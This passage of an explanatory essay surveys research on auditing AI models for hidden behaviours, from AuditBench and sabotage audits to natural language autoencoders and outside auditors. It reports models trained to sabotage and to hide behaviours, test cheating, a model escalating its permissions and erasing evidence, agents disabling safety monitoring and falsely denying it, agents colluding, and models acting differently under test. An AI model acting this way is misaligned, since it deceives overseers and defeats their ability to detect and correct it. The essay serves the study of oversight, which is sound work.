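With p = 0.13, the chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds is 43 per cent for four attempts and 75 per cent for ten. Part of the difficulty is therefore picking out the right answer when most of the agents return a wrong one. The researchers found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to success on this model. They had developed the agent on the same audit, so it may do worse on others.

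Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher then reviewed the reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

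The automated tester's own summary identified only one of the three sabotaging models. The tester had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost this evidence when it combined the results. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result provides little evidence about models that conceal their aims.

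### Fifty-six models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of having only one model by building a set of models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

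An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had ordinary chat, plus at most one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, written automatically | 58.0% |
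| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the auditor begins and the model completes | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each text itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only query the model. Their techniques were not new, and two come from the 2025 audit. They became effective when a second AI model wrote many varied texts, because the agent on its own used the techniques rarely or badly.

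Tools that read or change internal activity helped the agent on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. On this group, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but the best querying tool reached 86.6 per cent. On the models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with chat alone. The hardest models were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

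These results make internal access look less valuable than it did in 2025. But Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so they did not measure whether internal tools help an auditor who already has the best querying tools. The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have investigated programming.

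The querying tools may also have worked for much the same reason as the data search in 2025. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. When a model that praised Anthropic staff had to write the user's messages, it generated messages from fictional users who worked at Anthropic. In both cases, the auditor recovered traces of the training data without seeing it. A behaviour that came from no particular set of examples might leave no such trace.

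"Only querying" can also mean several kinds of access. Chat applications don't usually let customers write the start of the model's answer or make it write as the user, so an auditor restricted to a chat window would have had the version of the audit with the 35.5 per cent result.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar result for poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples of one task into the training data. Its method ranks tasks by how suspicious they look, using only the next-word probabilities from the model and its untampered base version. The affected task ranked in the top three for 73 of 108 poisoned models. When the ranking used the two models' internal values instead, that number fell to 25 or 29, depending on the values compared. Internal values put every affected task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which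 auditors seldom have.

An auditor who has the weights can also train the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows that light fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers them or search through prompts. So far, this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it properly with other ways of auditing.

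### Flaws in medical models

Two medical studies by Liu and Yang compared querying a network with having access to its weights more directly. The first, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict who would die. The data for one network undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the networks with a tool for running calculations. It found the affected group in all six attempts, and did as well with the predictions alone as with the weights. With the weights but no calculation tool, it became unreliable on networks with about 3,500 weights.

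Their second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used the records of real stroke patients. The researchers trained eight models and made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited the models only by requesting predictions, and each audit took about 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68. A script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

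An auditor of this sort can go through every input and compare the result with medical knowledge, so nobody has to suspect a particular input first, as someone had to with asthma in the pneumonia network. But the auditor's instructions in this study listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and it reported far more than the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw.

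Unsurprisingly, the weights added little here. The stroke models have 25 inputs, most of which are yes-or-no facts, so a few thousand well-chosen queries can map such a function quite closely. No number of queries can do this for a language model, because it accepts any text.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

All these audits looked for things that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. The names *max* and *min* suggest that the function returns numbers between a minimum and a maximum, but the code does something slightly different. When an AI investigator renamed them *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared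 in only 1 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and used them to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. They studied two models this way, using predictor models from three companies, and none of the tools improved the predictions.

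They suggest why the same tools had done better in earlier audits. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt, such as the name *max*. The tools generally reported both the name and the mistake, but almost never reported that the name had caused the mistake. One tool stated the cause explicitly in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change altered the behaviour.

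The test excluded interventions on internal activity, because those come close to running the experiment. It also covered only causes that someone can check by editing the prompt, and investigating those costs a dollar or two and needs no internal tool. Karvonen and colleagues point out that people most want internal tools for causes they can't check this way. Their result is a warning about those cases, because people have little reason to trust a tool's unchecked answers if it fails when they can check it.

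### From tests to ordinary use

People usually judge a model by its behaviour on tests, and there are several reasons why good results may not carry over. Barez and colleagues begin with test questions that also appear in the training data. Suppose that a model can solve 60 per cent of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the test. Its score will be

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

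and the extra 12 points will disappear in use. Models now train on so much of the web that such overlaps are hard to prevent, and even one copy of a test in the training data can raise the score.

A model may also pass by using a shortcut. If the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a model can do well by choosing it, without understanding the questions. Two models with the same score may therefore behave very differently once the questions change, as the hospital models in the underspecification study did on altered records.

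Tests for harmful behaviour can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests drawn from ordinary use, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in less than about 3/n of cases. For 2,100 tests, that is 0.14 per cent, which would still allow about 1,400 incidents in a million conversations. This limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, sometimes without being trained to. If a model does this, more tests of the same kind would make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

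One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Researchers at Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code to build its scenarios from, then measured how often an AI judge mistook the invented transcript for the real one. In scenarios designed to tempt a model to cheat on a task, the rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The real materials helped less when the task was implausible or the stakes were very high, which is the case in some of the most important tests.

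Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours in a network that no efficient test, however realistic, will find. Also, if a company keeps updating a model after release, it is soon running a different model from the one it tested.

### Descriptions of internal activity

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, its outputs won't show this. Here internal access has a clearer advantage. Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models. One turns a model's internal activity h into a text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the activity. Training reduces the error

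‖h − ĥ‖²

According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used such descriptions during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

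However, the formula does not require the text to be true. The two models could develop a private code in which false sentences carry the information needed to rebuild h. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this danger is real. One autoencoder that began its training by writing implausible descriptions ended up recovering 68 per cent of the variation in the activity, compared with 70 per cent for a standard one. In another experiment, the descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple weighted sums classified the same activity better than the descriptions did.

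A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate. In the Mythos case, investigators could confirm the removal of evidence without the tool, and the description added only a possible reason for it. The grader cases are harder to confirm because the model never mentioned a grader. Auditors could vary the signs of grading in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

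### Outside auditors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI has the weights, the training data and the records of what its agents did, but even complete access was evidently not enough to explain their behavior.

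Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, helps to show why such cases matter even if the damage is small. Drawing on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he separates trust that a system is capable and reliable (performance trust) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). One doesn't establish the other. An agent that completes nearly all its tasks has earned performance trust, but a false denial gives people reason to doubt its sincerity and ethics, and every report it makes about its own work.

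Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. How much the auditors can find will depend on what the companies let them see.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for extensive access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune a copy to see what the model could easily be made to do. The paper also calls for giving auditors information from outside the model, such as the company's training methods, training data, and internal test results.

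The later experiments support some parts of this case better than others. Tools that read internal activity have added little where good querying was possible. Training data was central to the successful audits in 2025, and the fine-tuning method requires a model the auditor can change. The best querying tools require control over the exact text the model receives. A company could provide all of this except the data without revealing the model's weights, by running the auditors' tools itself and returning the results.

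An arrangement like that would also help with security. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, so every additional copy is a risk. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, with contracts to protect its secrets. Training data is harder to share because it may include private or commercially valuable material, but auditors could search it on the company's computers.

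Audits are also expensive because they take a lot of expert time. AI auditors are much cheaper, but they miss things. *How good are slop-vestigators?*, a 2026 forum post, tested how well AI agents could repeat a human investigation of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board on a wiki. The best agent covered 51 per cent of the human findings. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the colluding agents came from inside an AI company. This remained true when the testers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so bias in favour of OpenAI doesn't explain it. An auditor who relies on one company's models may miss whatever those models tend to miss.

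The remaining concern is false confidence. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 87 per cent of such behaviours, as the best tool did on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean report lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If the auditor finds 22 per cent, as on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8 per cent. The two reports might look the same, so to tell them apart readers would need the auditor's success rate on planted behaviours and some reason to think that planted behaviours are as hard to find as real ones.
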